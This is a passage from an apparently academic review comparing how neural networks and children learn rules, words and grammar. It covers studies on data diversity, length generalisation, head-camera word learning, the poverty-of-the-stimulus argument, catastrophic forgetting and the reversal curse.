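| Number of different examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Tokens tied to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The second row is the most informative. When every token was tied to a role, half the vocabulary appeared only as A and half only as B, so the third token alone was enough to identify the pattern. Networks trained on these data learned this shortcut. They were almost perfect on ordinary test prompts but failed when the researchers swapped the roles. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, however, the networks passed the swapped test even when every token had been tied to a role, probably because memorising that many roles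 was harder than learning the pattern.

The other rows are harder to interpret. With only 200 examples, the networks memorised the training prompts and failed on new ones, so the low flip rate is weak evidence about how a network generalises. The set of ten rules used longer patterns, such as ABCBA, than the set of two, so the sets differed in pattern length as well as in the number of rules.

The flip rate also depends on how long the model is trained. Li and Webb report it from when accuracy first reached 95%, but with small vocabularies, much longer training eventually raised it sharply. Low diversity can therefore delay a representation of the rule without preventing it. Differences in training length may also explain why the flip rate seems to be 5% in one experiment and 98% in another, even though both used 100 tokens, two rules and no tied roles.

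Network size also affected the delay. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate, and took about 6.5 times as long to develop a high flip rate. A two-layer network already had a flip rate of 96% when it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the larger one learned first. Limiting a learner's capacity can therefore have the same effect as varying the data.

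Li and Webb next removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols. One version had separate weights for every position, and another used the same weights for the three roles a token plays in attention. Both still had flip rates of 100%. A third, with a different way of scoring attention, averaged about 90%. Even a plain feed-forward network, which has no attention, reached 100% in all five runs, but it needed about twice as much training as the transformer. Tying tokens to roles lowered its flip rate in the same way.

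Both transformers and feed-forward networks also succeeded on a second task, linking people to their attributes. For example, after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the next word should be "tall". Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, rather than architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms in networks.

Li and Webb's evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad. A flip shows that part of the network's activity carries the rule, but they acknowledge that they don't know how the feed-forward network uses it. All the prompts for a given set of rules were also the same length. Their results show that several architectures can learn this kind of rule from varied data, but architecture may still matter for other rules. Even so, the results support the experience view more strongly than the failure of recurrent networks to learn the character task in context would have suggested.

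### New combinations of familiar parts

People can usually understand familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations, an ability called systematic generalisation. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, Del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the training data alone could produce it. They trained a transformer on computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects, together with written descriptions that had some words missing. The network had to fill in the missing words, such as an object's shape. Cubes and cylinders appeared only in certain colours during training, and in the other colours during the test.

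With eight colours, the network almost always identified the shape correctly in familiar combinations of shape and colour, and almost always got it wrong in new ones. Random guessing among the three shapes would have been right a third of the time, so the network had evidently learned the combinations. Training on more images made it slightly worse on new combinations.

Changing the distribution worked much better. Limiting each image to three colours raised shape accuracy on new combinations by up to 14.8 percentage points. This limit is a form of burstiness because it clusters colours by image. It also made colour harder to learn, and accuracy at naming colours fell by up to 14.3 points. Randomly shifting the hue of whole images raised shape accuracy by up to 15 points.

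Increasing the number of colours from 8 to 216 produced the largest gain, of up to 89 points. Even with a quarter of the images, the network trained on 216 colours did far better than the one trained on eight colours with the full set. Del Río and colleagues had expected this because a longer list of combinations is harder to memorise, so the network benefits more from detecting shape and colour separately.

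Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, applied a similar idea to language. They were responding to the philosophers Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks lack systematic generalisation and so can't be good models of the mind. Lake and Baroni invented a small language in which "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "repeat three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. Another word, "kiki", swaps what comes before and after it. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then interpreted new instructions correctly 80.7% of the time.

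The researchers then trained a standard transformer on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Every task included examples and new instructions to interpret. Word meanings changed from task to task, so the network had to work them out from the examples. The network was right 82.4% of the time on the language that the people had learned, which was not among the training tasks.

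The network also made errors like people's, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. But Lake and Baroni had included such errors in the training data at roughly the human rate, so the similarity is not evidence that people and the network share a mechanism. They also took the 82.4% figure from the most systematic of ten training runs.

A standard benchmark gives clearer evidence about the effect of the training data. The network learns the meaning of "jump" in isolation, then has to interpret instructions such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of these wrong. After training in which the meanings of words kept changing, the error rate was 0.22%. Lake and Baroni write that neither the systematic behaviour nor the human-like biases were inherent in the architecture.

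After the same training, the network got every item wrong when the benchmark required longer outputs than those in training. It also failed on three types of new and more complex sentence. In the invented language, though, it handled longer outputs slightly better than people did (77.8% compared with 72.5%). Lake and Baroni conclude that practice helps with new tasks that resemble the practice tasks, but will not enable a standard network to handle tasks outside that range. They also say that children could not plausibly acquire the ability through thousands of artificial grammars, although practice in combining words may help them too.

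### Which rules transformers extend to longer strings

A rule such as "the brackets must match" applies to strings of any length, so a network that has learned it from short strings should also follow it on longer ones. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) tested this with 125 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. They trained transformers to report the machine's state throughout strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500.

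The transformers stayed almost perfect on some languages well beyond the training length, but on others their accuracy fell sharply soon after 50 symbols. The languages on which they stayed accurate were those in a class called C-RASP, which contains the languages that a program can recognise by counting earlier positions and comparing the counts. Yang and colleagues found a procedure that determines whether a given regular language belongs to this class.

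Two of their examples look almost identical. Every string in the first language is a series of the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, while the second language uses the blocks *ab* and *aabb*. By their criterion, only the first language is in C-RASP.

A running score goes up by 1 for each *a* and down by 1 for each *b*. In the first language, a score of −1 can occur after the first letter of *bbaa*, when the next letter must be *b*, or after the third, when the next must be *a*. A network can tell these two cases apart by counting how many times the score has been −1 and subtracting twice the number of times it has been −2. The result is 1 after the first letter and 0 after the third, however many blocks came before.

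In the second language, a score of 1 is similarly ambiguous, but the same method fails. The strings *aabba* and *abaab* both end with a score of 1, and in both the score has been 0 twice (including at the start), 1 three times and 2 once. But *aabba* has just begun a new block and could continue with either letter, while *abaab* is in the middle of *aabb* and must continue with *b*. More elaborate counts might separate these two strings, but the theory implies that no fixed program of this kind works for strings of every length.

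The difficulty comes from how attention works. Yang and colleagues removed information about position from their transformers, so a head in the first layer gives identical symbols the same weight wherever they occur. The head can measure how common a symbol is but can't pick out the most recent one. Later layers can count how often an earlier count met some condition, so a network could find how many times the score has been −2. But they still can't reliably retrieve the last relevant symbol over any distance.

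More data of the same kind did not help. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 of the languages with 100,000 strings each instead of 10,000, and found the same division. They found it again with 50 more complex languages and training strings of up to 200 symbols. The networks had already learned the training data, reaching 100% accuracy at the training lengths, but their solutions worked only up to about those lengths.

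The failures are convincing because the researchers tried hard to make the networks succeed. For each language, they tried many network sizes and learning rates and kept the settings that worked best on the longest strings. They also tried up to 1,000 random starting points per language, stopping once five runs had mastered the training lengths. Across those runs, the networks consistently failed on the languages outside C-RASP.

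The exact boundary depends on the learner, though. Transformers with information about position can extend a different set of languages. C-RASP cannot express whether a count is odd or even. In experiments by Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, the LSTM was far more accurate than the transformer at learning a language that depends on this distinction. Yang and colleagues did not test large language models, whose abilities also depend on their training text and prompts.

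### What diversity can and cannot supply

The results on length limit Li and Webb's conclusion but do not contradict their findings. All the architectures Li and Webb tested could represent the difference between ABA and ABB in a prompt of fixed length, so whether a network learned the pattern or a substitute for it depended on the training data. Yang and colleagues tested one architecture on many rules, some of which it could not carry out at every length.

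Diversity in the training data helps by making the alternatives to a rule fail or become hard to learn. When any token can play either role, a network can't infer the pattern from the token's identity, and when words keep changing their meanings, it can't rely on stored meanings. The partial-exposure test shows that diversity helps only if it removes the misleading correlation, because adding some combinations and omitting others can create a new one.

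This supports the experience view for rules that a network can represent. A learner doesn't need a ready-made rule, or even attention, to learn to continue ABA patterns with new words. But it does need operations from which it can build the rule, and data can't supply those. For example, the past-tense network of 1986 could not have learned to treat "algal" and "algalgal" differently, however many or varied its training verbs, because its coding turned both words into the same input.

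## What children's experience contains and what networks learn from it

Researchers can vary a network's training data until it learns a rule, but no one designs a child's experience this way. Researchers disagree about whether what children see and hear is rich enough to explain what they learn. Until recently, the only way to find out what a learner gets from such input was to study children. Now researchers can also train networks on recordings from cameras worn on children's heads, or on about as much language as a child hears.

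### Syllables and word boundaries

Speakers don't pause between words, so an infant who knows no words has to work out where they begin and end. One clue is the transitional probability between syllables:

TP = P(next syllable | current syllable)

In speech to infants, "by" often follows "ba", as in "baby", but a great many syllables can follow "by".

*Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates* describes a 1996 experiment in which Saffran, Aslin and Newport tested whether 8-month-olds can use this clue. The infants heard a two-minute monotonous stream of four invented three-syllable words in random order. The transitional probability was 1 within a word, where each syllable determined the next, and 1/3 across a boundary, where any of the other three words could follow. *Structured Sequence Learning* gives "bidakupadotigolabidaku" as an example of such a stream. Infants later looked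 longer when they heard part-words, such as "kupado", than when they heard words, so they could tell the two apart.

The infants might have distinguished words from part-words just by counting how often each occurred. If each word occurs 60 times, a given part-word occurs only about 20 times, because a particular word follows another only a third of the time. A later experiment by Aslin and colleagues controlled for these counts, and infants still told the two apart.

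Even newborns can do some of this. Fló, Benjamin and colleagues (2022), in *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech*, played a similar stream to sleeping newborns. Within two minutes, the newborns' brain activity began to follow the rhythm of the words. Afterwards, their brains responded differently to triplets that began with the wrong syllable, but not to triplets with errors later in the word. Newborns therefore seem to come with the ability to track these probabilities, though which words they find depends on the speech they hear.

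Variety, like repetition, can help infants learn. Gómez (2002) used three-word strings in which the first word always predicted the third. The chance of predicting the middle word from the first was 1 in 3 when there were three possible middle words, and 1 in 24 when there were 24. Eighteen-month-olds learned the link between the first and third words only when there were 24 middle words. As in Li and Webb's networks, variety seems to have helped by making an alternative pattern less useful.

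### What head cameras record

Homes are much messier than these artificial languages. Researchers study what infants see there by attaching small cameras to their heads. Smith and Slone (2017), in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, describe toddlers' visual experience as extremely skewed, because they see a very few things again and again and most things rarely. Their view usually changes slowly and smoothly from one moment to the next. According to *EgoActive*, what infants see also changes with age, partly because they gain control of their heads and then learn to move around by themselves. A child's data therefore have a natural curriculum, unlike the shuffled photographs in most image datasets.

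Smith and Slone argue that this mixture helps children learn to recognise both common and rare things. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) makes a related proposal about repeated views of individual objects, such as one child's own cup. It uses mealtime recordings from a collection covering 100 infants aged 3 weeks to 24 months. The researchers chose eight kinds of object that were common in the recordings and whose names are among the first 100 nouns that American children learn. Because of this selection, the eight kinds alone can't show that frequently seeing an object leads children to learn its name early.

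In *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, Tsutsui and Crandall (2021) provide better evidence that the child's view matters. They recorded children and parents playing together with 24 toys, and trained networks to recognise the toys from one view or the other. Networks trained on the children's views did significantly better, although the toys and the room were the same. Children partly create these views by moving around and handling things, so their own behaviour helps determine the distribution of the data they learn from.

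A head camera also records what is in view without showing where the infant is looking. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* cites an eye-tracking study of toy play in which infants who heard an object's name tended to pick out one object instead of looking over many. A network that receives the whole picture may therefore face more ambiguity than the child did.

### Learning words from a child's recordings

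If a banana is often in view when someone says "banana", a learner could work out the word's meaning by keeping track of what is in view each time the word is spoken. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. Critics have argued that real scenes are too cluttered for it to work, and early computer models avoided the problem by using hand-written lists of the objects present. *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) was the first to simulate infant word learning from raw head-camera video.

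Most recent work uses contrastive networks, which learn to give a video frame and the words spoken at that moment similar representations. If s(i, j) is the similarity between frame i and utterance j, the loss for frame i is

loss = −log( e^s(i, i) / Σ e^s(i, j) )

with the sum running over all the utterances in a batch. For a batch of 256, a network that can't tell which utterance belongs to the frame has a loss of about 5.5, the natural logarithm of 256. The loss approaches zero as the correct pair becomes much more similar than the others.

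In 2024 Vong and colleagues trained a network of this kind on about 61 hours of video from a single child. It learned to match words to objects, even in photographs from outside the recordings. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) extended the result to recordings from other children and to several network designs, although what the networks learned differed from child to child.

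Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. They trained the visual part of the network first and then kept it fixed, to separate learning to see objects from learning to link words to them. One version of the visual part was trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet, and another only on the children's videos. The test covered words for 60 common objects. For each word, the network had to choose the matching photograph from four, so guessing would score 25%.

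The best network with vision trained on internet data scored 81.6%. Networks with vision trained on the children's videos did better than chance once they had enough data, but they scored far below the internet-trained networks at every amount of data. Their visual representations were good enough to sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the difficulty seems to have been in linking words to objects in cluttered frames. The gap remained when the test pictures came from head cameras instead of the internet.

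The two kinds of visual training differ in quantity as well as content. The full collection of 2,701 hours is only about eight months of a child's waking life, so more video of the same kind might narrow the gap. Frank and colleagues cite earlier work by Orhan and Lake, *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), as evidence that head-camera video is hard to learn from. They suggest that children might learn good visual representations from experience or partly inherit them, so the result is consistent with both the experience view and the learner view.

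Most of what the children heard was of little use for learning nouns. An AI model judged that only 10% of utterances referred to something visible, though a comparison with human ratings suggests that the true figure is about 16%. Training on just these 10% raised the best score to 88.8%. Removing them from the full data greatly reduced accuracy, whereas removing an equal number of other utterances slightly improved it.

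Total hours of experience therefore overstate how much a child can learn about nouns, unless the child can recognise the useful moments. Toddlers are sensitive to what a speaker is attending to, which should help. The networks in this experiment relied on a commercial AI model to select the moments. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and Villar Corrales, 2026) reports more generally that current methods for training networks on images and text rely on the close match between the two in curated web data, and fail to exploit the loose match in infants' recordings.

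Most of these networks also go through shuffled data many times. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, instead trained a network in a single pass through a child's recordings in their original order, and it still learned some words. However, the network stored some earlier frames and utterances, so it could train on those more than once.

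### The poverty of the stimulus

Nouns like "banana" are relatively easy to learn from experience, because someone can point at the object. Linguists have found grammar much harder to explain this way. In his poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, Chomsky reasoned that the sentences children hear are compatible with several rules, yet children reliably settle on the right one. He concluded that they must have innate biases specific to language. Every learner needs some bias, so the dispute is about whether a general one would be enough.

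The standard example is the English yes/no question. To turn "The man will leave" into "Will the man leave?", a child could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give the same result here, but they differ for "The man who did read the book will leave". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct "Will the man who did read the book leave?" By one count, fewer than 0.1% of the sentences that adults say to children distinguish the two rules.

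A child can still hear thousands of sentences of a rare type. The CHILDES collection of conversations with children has about 26 million words in 5 million utterances. At that ratio, a child who hears 30 million words hears almost 6 million utterances, and 0.1% of those would be nearly 6,000. The argument therefore depends on how much a learner can do with at most a few thousand examples spread over several years.

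Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained networks on 10 to 100 million words and tested four constructions that linguists have used in such arguments. Each test item was a pair of sentences, and a network was correct if it found the grammatical one more predictable. Besides questions, the items covered:

- binding, which allows "The boy said the girl likes herself" but not "The boy said the girl likes himself"
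- islands, parts of a sentence from which a question word can't move, as in "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- "wanna", which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The table shows transformers' scores, and guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the older children's results from earlier studies, which used different tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

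| Construction | Child-like text, 10 million words | Child-like text, 100 million | Wikipedia, 100 million | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.0% | 51.9% | 60.4% | 80% (about 4½ to 6 years) |
| Binding | 53.4% | 73.1% | 60.7% | 89% (6 to 6½ years) |
| Islands | 67.9% | 81.5% | 77.5% | 78% to 93% (4 to 5 years) |
| "Wanna" | 64.9% | 92.1% | 65.7% | no comparable figure |

More data helped transformers more than LSTMs. On child-like text, the transformers' average rose from 60.3% to 74.7% and the LSTMs' from 64.1% to 71.5%. The transformers trained on 10 million words were also smaller, so the extra data may not explain all of their gain. Yang and colleagues also tested 5-gram models, which predict each word from the previous four. These still scored below 50% on binding after training on 100 million words.

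The results for binding and islands are evidence against the argument. Yang and colleagues also trained networks on text that excluded every sentence directly demonstrating the rules for questions or binding. This made little consistent difference, so the networks must have learned what they knew about binding from other sentences.

On questions, the original example, however, transformers barely exceeded chance and did not improve with more child-like text. After 100 million words, even the 5-gram model did better (57.5%), so a score a few points above 50% is poor evidence that a network has learned the rule. GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model of the same design as the larger transformers, scored 78.7%, but it had trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

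Yang and colleagues write that networks learned questions, binding and "wanna" better from child-like text than from Wikipedia. Their scores support this for "wanna", which Wikipedia hardly ever uses, and for binding at 100 million words, but networks trained on Wikipedia did better on questions at every size. The text is also only loosely child-like, since only 9 million of the 100 million words come from conversations with children, while 22 million come from simple stories written by AI. Networks may learn regularities from those stories that the AI picked up from far more text than any child hears.

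The team then tried giving transformers biases meant to help them learn. They trained some on artificial nested sequences first, used the grammatical structure of each sentence to guide others' attention, and made others favour recent words early in training, to imitate young children's limited memory. The last two methods gave the best results on broader tests of grammar, but on the four disputed constructions the benefits were small and inconsistent. So neither a child-sized amount of text nor these particular biases produced learning as efficient as a child's.

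### Learning what not to say

Children also have to learn not to generalise too far. English allows both "The water boiled" and "Dad boiled the water", so a child who has heard "The baby laughed" may say "Mom laughed the baby". Parents rarely correct such errors systematically, but children eventually stop making them.

There are two main explanations of how children learn not to say "Mom laughed the baby". According to entrenchment, every ordinary use of "laugh" is evidence against the uses a child never hears. According to preemption, the important evidence is a rival construction with the same meaning. If "Mom laughed the baby" were possible, people wouldn't keep saying "Mom made the baby laugh". The two explanations are hard to separate in people, because every "made the baby laugh" is also a use of "laugh".

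*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* separated the two by training transformers on edited copies of CHILDES. For each of six verbs (go, laugh, cry, sleep, sneeze and smile), the researchers removed all sentences of the "made someone laugh" type from one copy, and the same number of other uses of the verb from another. They then measured the models' surprisal at sentences such as "Tommy laugh Mary". The verb is in its basic form because the researchers had removed endings from all the words.

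If preemption were at work, removing "made someone laugh" should have made the error more likely, but it generally made the error less likely. The researchers suggest that the networks treat the two constructions as related rather than competing, because verbs like "boil" occur in both. As evidence, they found that when a batch of training data contained a "made someone laugh" sentence, the networks' predictions for both constructions tended to change in the same direction.

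Removing such sentences for all verbs at once, 7,452 in total, did produce a weak preemption effect. One proposed reason is that this also removes the evidence that the constructions are related. But the result was the same when the researchers kept the sentences with verbs like "boil", which counts against that explanation.

These results are not strong evidence against preemption in children. Some of the changes to the data were tiny. For example, "smile" lost only 15 of its 724 uses. The networks also had only the words, whereas a child who hears "Mom made the baby laugh" can often see that Mom caused the laughing, and so notice that the speaker avoided the shorter "Mom laughed the baby". The results don't establish entrenchment either, because both copies lost the same number of uses of each verb.

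### Whether classes come before particular words

A learner needs to know something about classes of verbs to judge that "laugh" differs from "boil". Researchers disagree about whether children start with such classes. On the exemplar-first account, children first store particular uses of verbs and generalise only gradually. This fits the finding that young children often use a verb only in structures they have heard it in. On the abstraction-first account, general patterns come early. This fits errors such as "you can't happy me" and children's ability to interpret a new verb from the structure of the sentence.

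Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested which account describes a small version of GPT-2. At many points in training, they compared its predictions for the next word after phrases such as "gave it to the" and "went to the". Verbs of giving call for a recipient, while verbs of motion call for a place. The network began to distinguish the two classes about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish verbs within each class. For another pair of classes, with phrases such as "speak with the" and "spray it with the", it began to make both kinds of distinction at the same time.

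By contrast, in a comparison model that only counted the words occurring with each verb, individual verbs diverged first and the classes became distinct later. The text alone therefore did not determine the order in which the network learned.

One possible explanation is that GPT-2, like the deep linear networks described earlier, learns widely shared patterns first. If so, abstraction-first learning would come from the data and the learning procedure together, without built-in grammatical categories. Jian and Manning also found that several constructions appeared in a fixed order, but they note that differences in frequency could explain this.

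The process is easier to see with artificial languages. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained a transformer on a language with three nested levels of word categories. The network had learned the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the finest by step 134,000.

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026), the same researchers measured when networks start to remember particular sentences. Their language had six categories of ten words, and every sentence had six words in one of two possible orders. A network that knew only the grammar would need

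1 + 6 · log₂ 10 ≈ 20.9 bits

to encode a sentence: one bit for the order and about 3.3 for each word. An untrained network would need 35.4 bits. If a network needs fewer than 20.9 bits for a sentence it has seen, it must remember something about that sentence.

At first, the figures for seen and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.9, so the networks were learning the categories. With much longer training, the two larger networks went below 20.9 on seen sentences and got worse on unseen ones, while the smallest stayed close to 20.9 on both. This is the reverse of the exemplar-first order. It shows that learning from examples doesn't have to begin with memorising them, but it doesn't explain why young children's speech is often conservative.

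### Comparing amounts of experience

Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from about 6 million to 60 million. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text contain nearly 7 billion words, assuming six characters per word including the space. A child who hears 10 million words a year would need more than 600 years to hear as many.

Children also see, touch and interact with people, which could explain part of the difference. But Yang and colleagues note that blind children acquire language without visual input, so sight can't be essential. Children may also learn differently. By their first birthday, children have had more hours of experience than the networks of Frank and colleagues, but recognise few of the words in the picture test. In their second year, children improve much more steeply than the networks.

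In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) finds that children learn more from each additional unit of language than from the one before. Language models instead show constant proportional returns, even when trained on speech to children. Frank suggests that children's growing efficiency may explain why they need so much less data than language models.

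It is not clear what causes the acceleration. Frank and colleagues list children's improving memory, attention, visual representations and understanding of other people as possible causes. Some of the acceleration may be only apparent, if children become better at showing what they already know. If maturation is the cause, that would support the learner view, but earlier learning can also speed up later learning. For example, the toddlers who learned four names for shapes went on to learn other nouns faster.

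### What a network's success proves

When a network with no innate knowledge of language learns something from the input a child receives, its success refutes the claim that no such learner could do so. This result applies only to the input the network actually received. Frank and colleagues' best network shows that children's recordings contain enough information to link many nouns to objects, but only for a learner that can already see well.

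Children don't necessarily learn in the same way as that network, which made 20 passes through its data and ignored the order of words in each sentence. Frank and colleagues think that any resemblance to children probably comes from the structure of the problem rather than from a shared mechanism. A network's failure is even less conclusive. The transformers did poorly on questions, but another general-purpose learner, or the same transformers with richer input, might succeed.

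How a network succeeds also affects which theory its success supports. Some linguists have cited language models as proof that a learner can acquire language by storing examples, because the models are large enough to memorise a great deal. If Jian and Manning are right that GPT-2 learned classes of verbs at least as early as individual verbs, its success is better evidence for the abstraction-first account than for one based on stored examples.

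## Where people and networks differ after the same training

What a learner acquires depends on more than the training data. When researchers give adults and networks the same pictures, sentences or invented words, the two often reach similar accuracy on that material, but they differ in what they remember when the task changes and in what they conclude from a fact.

### Practising one task at a time

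In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) taught about 200 adults which trees to plant in two gardens. In one garden only a tree's leafiness mattered, and in the other only its number of branches. Participants had to discover this from the reward after each choice. Everyone had 200 trials per garden. One group finished the first garden before starting the second, another switched gardens every 20 trials, a third switched every 2 trials, and a fourth saw the gardens in random order. The final test used new trees, with the gardens in random order and no feedback.

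The group trained in two long blocks did best, beating the random-order group by about half a standard deviation. It did better even on trials where the garden had just changed, although it had seen only one such change in training. A convolutional network, by contrast, did better with random order, becoming almost perfect at both gardens. When trained in blocks, it lost what it had learned about one garden as it trained on the other, and its accuracy fell to chance.

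This is catastrophic forgetting, which also made Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's transformers, but not people, lose one strategy when training came in blocks. Gradient descent reduces the error only on the examples it receives, and the second block has none from the first garden. A simple network might multiply leafiness and branchiness, each between −1 and 1, by one weight each and plant the tree if the sum is positive. Training on the first garden drives the weights to (1, 0), and training on the second then drives them to (0, 1). After both blocks, the network ignores leafiness and gets half the first garden's trees right, the same as guessing. If trees from both gardens come in random order instead, the weights settle at (½, ½), which gives the right answer for 75% of the trees in each garden. A larger network that also receives the garden as an input can find weights that suit both,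 but training on one garden alone can still overwrite what it learned about the other.

After random practice, people made errors that partly resembled that compromise. They were more likely than the blocked group to judge trees in both gardens by a single mixture of leafiness and branchiness.

Blocked training doesn't always help people. When Flesch and colleagues made each rule depend on a combination of leafiness and branchiness, which is hard to put into words, the four groups scored about equally. The blocked group learned the rules more precisely but made more random errors. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* cites evidence that varied practice helps people learn sports, foreign languages and mathematical concepts. But *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* found that blocked training helped people predict what happened next in 200 short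 stories, where the plot depended on which café the story was set in.

Flesch and colleagues also asked new participants to arrange the trees by similarity before training. Those who already treated leafiness and branchiness as separate properties benefited most from blocked training. To give the classifier similar prior knowledge, the researchers first trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, on pictures of trees without gardens or rewards. It had to pass each picture through only two units, which came to represent leafiness and branchiness. Giving the classifier this representation as well reduced its forgetting but did not eliminate it.

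The remedy supports the experience view, because earlier exposure to trees changed the effect of training order. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* later modelled the same human data by changing the learner instead of its earlier experience. The model used Hebbian learning to tie different hidden units to each garden, and its signal for the current garden faded gradually, so that frequent switching would blur the distinction between the two gardens.

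### Why similar tasks interfere more

People do forget earlier tasks under some conditions. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) asked 305 people to learn where six plants grow on a ring in summer and in winter. Each plant's winter location was a fixed angle from its summer location, such as 120° clockwise. Participants then learned six new plants, for which the angle stayed the same or changed by 30° or 180°, depending on the group. Finally, they returned to the first six plants, without feedback on the winter locations. The researchers also trained a separate linear network, with two layers of weights, on each participant's sequence of trials.

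In both people and networks, a similar rule made the second task easier at first but harmed performance on the first task more. The networks applied the new angle to the old plants after a 30° change, but returned to the correct original angle after a 180° change. Holton and colleagues traced the difference to the hidden layer. With similar rules, the network represented both sets of plants along the same directions of activity, so changing the rule for one set also changed it for the other. With opposite rules, it formed new directions at right angles to the old ones, which took longer to learn but left the first rule intact. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports similar interference in the human brain and a network when tasks were alike but not identical.

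People fell into two groups, which the average does not show. After the 30° change, 47.5% of those who had learned the second task used the new angle on the old plants, and the rest returned to the original angle. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters. They produced a similar split in networks by changing only the size of the starting weights. In the table, 1 means no error and guessing would give 0.5.

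| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Networks, small starting weights | Networks, large starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy on meeting the second task | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Winter location of a plant never shown in winter | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Summer locations, which have no rule | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

A learner that carries over the old angle will be wrong by 30° out of a possible 180°. That is a drop of 0.17, exactly the drop in the networks with small weights. Lumpers did better than that on average, perhaps because some of them adjusted within the first few plants. Splitters seem to have memorised locations instead of relying on the rule. They were also better at recalling which plants had come first (90% compared with 76%).

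These results don't contradict the tree experiment, in which the same kind of tree required different answers in different gardens and a picture showed which garden applied. Here, each rule had its own plants, and no cue showed when the rule changed. How much a network forgets therefore depends on how the tasks overlap, as well as on whether they come in blocks.

The experiment supports each view on a different point. The relation between the tasks had the same effect on people and networks, as the experience view predicts. But people with equivalent training ended up with opposite strategies, and so did networks that differed only in their starting weights. Holton and colleagues caution that the size of the starting weights has no direct counterpart in the brain, and say they don't know whether a lumper on this task would also be a lumper on another.

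### Learning speed and the generalisation lag

People are often said to need far fewer examples than networks. *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics* (Huber, Mast and Wichmann, 2024) tested this with computer-generated objects that were new to both. The objects belonged to three families, and their shapes varied as those of relatives do. Twelve people and six image networks went through the same 36 labelled pictures six times and took a test on 51 new pictures after each pass. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, to partly make up for adults' knowledge of objects.

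| Learner | Final or best accuracy, training pictures | Final or best accuracy, new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79% | 75% |
| Three older convolutional networks | 92% | 75% |
| Three newer networks | 96% | 83% |

Huber and colleagues measured data efficiency as the gain in accuracy on new pictures per training picture, and found it to be similar in people and networks. They measured the generalisation lag as

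lag = average of (accuracy on training pictures − accuracy on new pictures)

over the passes in which the learner was above chance and still improving. For people it was 0.002, so they did as well on new pictures as on the ones they were studying. For the networks it ranged from 0.05 to about 0.25. Larger networks, or those more accurate on ImageNet, did not have smaller lags.

Huber and colleagues conclude that networks first learn details of the training pictures and only later generalise from them, while people generalise immediately. But the older networks did as well as people on new pictures, and the gap arose because they did much better on the training pictures. People who glimpse 36 unfamiliar objects may generalise "immediately" partly because they can't memorise the pictures. Under either explanation, the networks learned more about individual pictures than people did from the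 same data.

Huber and colleagues analysed only seven of the twelve people, leaving out one who started above chance and four who showed no clear learning. For networks whose accuracy on new pictures declined, they used the result from the best training pass. The evidence for equal efficiency is therefore limited to one set of objects and to people who learned the task.

### Reversing a learned statement

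Someone who learns that X is bigger than Jupiter also knows that Jupiter is smaller than X. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make certain words more probable after others. This helps the model with the reversed statement only if the adjustment happens to carry over to a different string of words.

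In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (2025), Han and McClelland compared people and models on the same new facts, which came from an invented ranking of Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy by chess ability. During training, learners judged whether statements about neighbours in the ranking were true or false, and each pair of names always appeared in the same order. The test covered all ten pairs in both orders, so it included reversed statements and comparisons between names further apart in the ranking.

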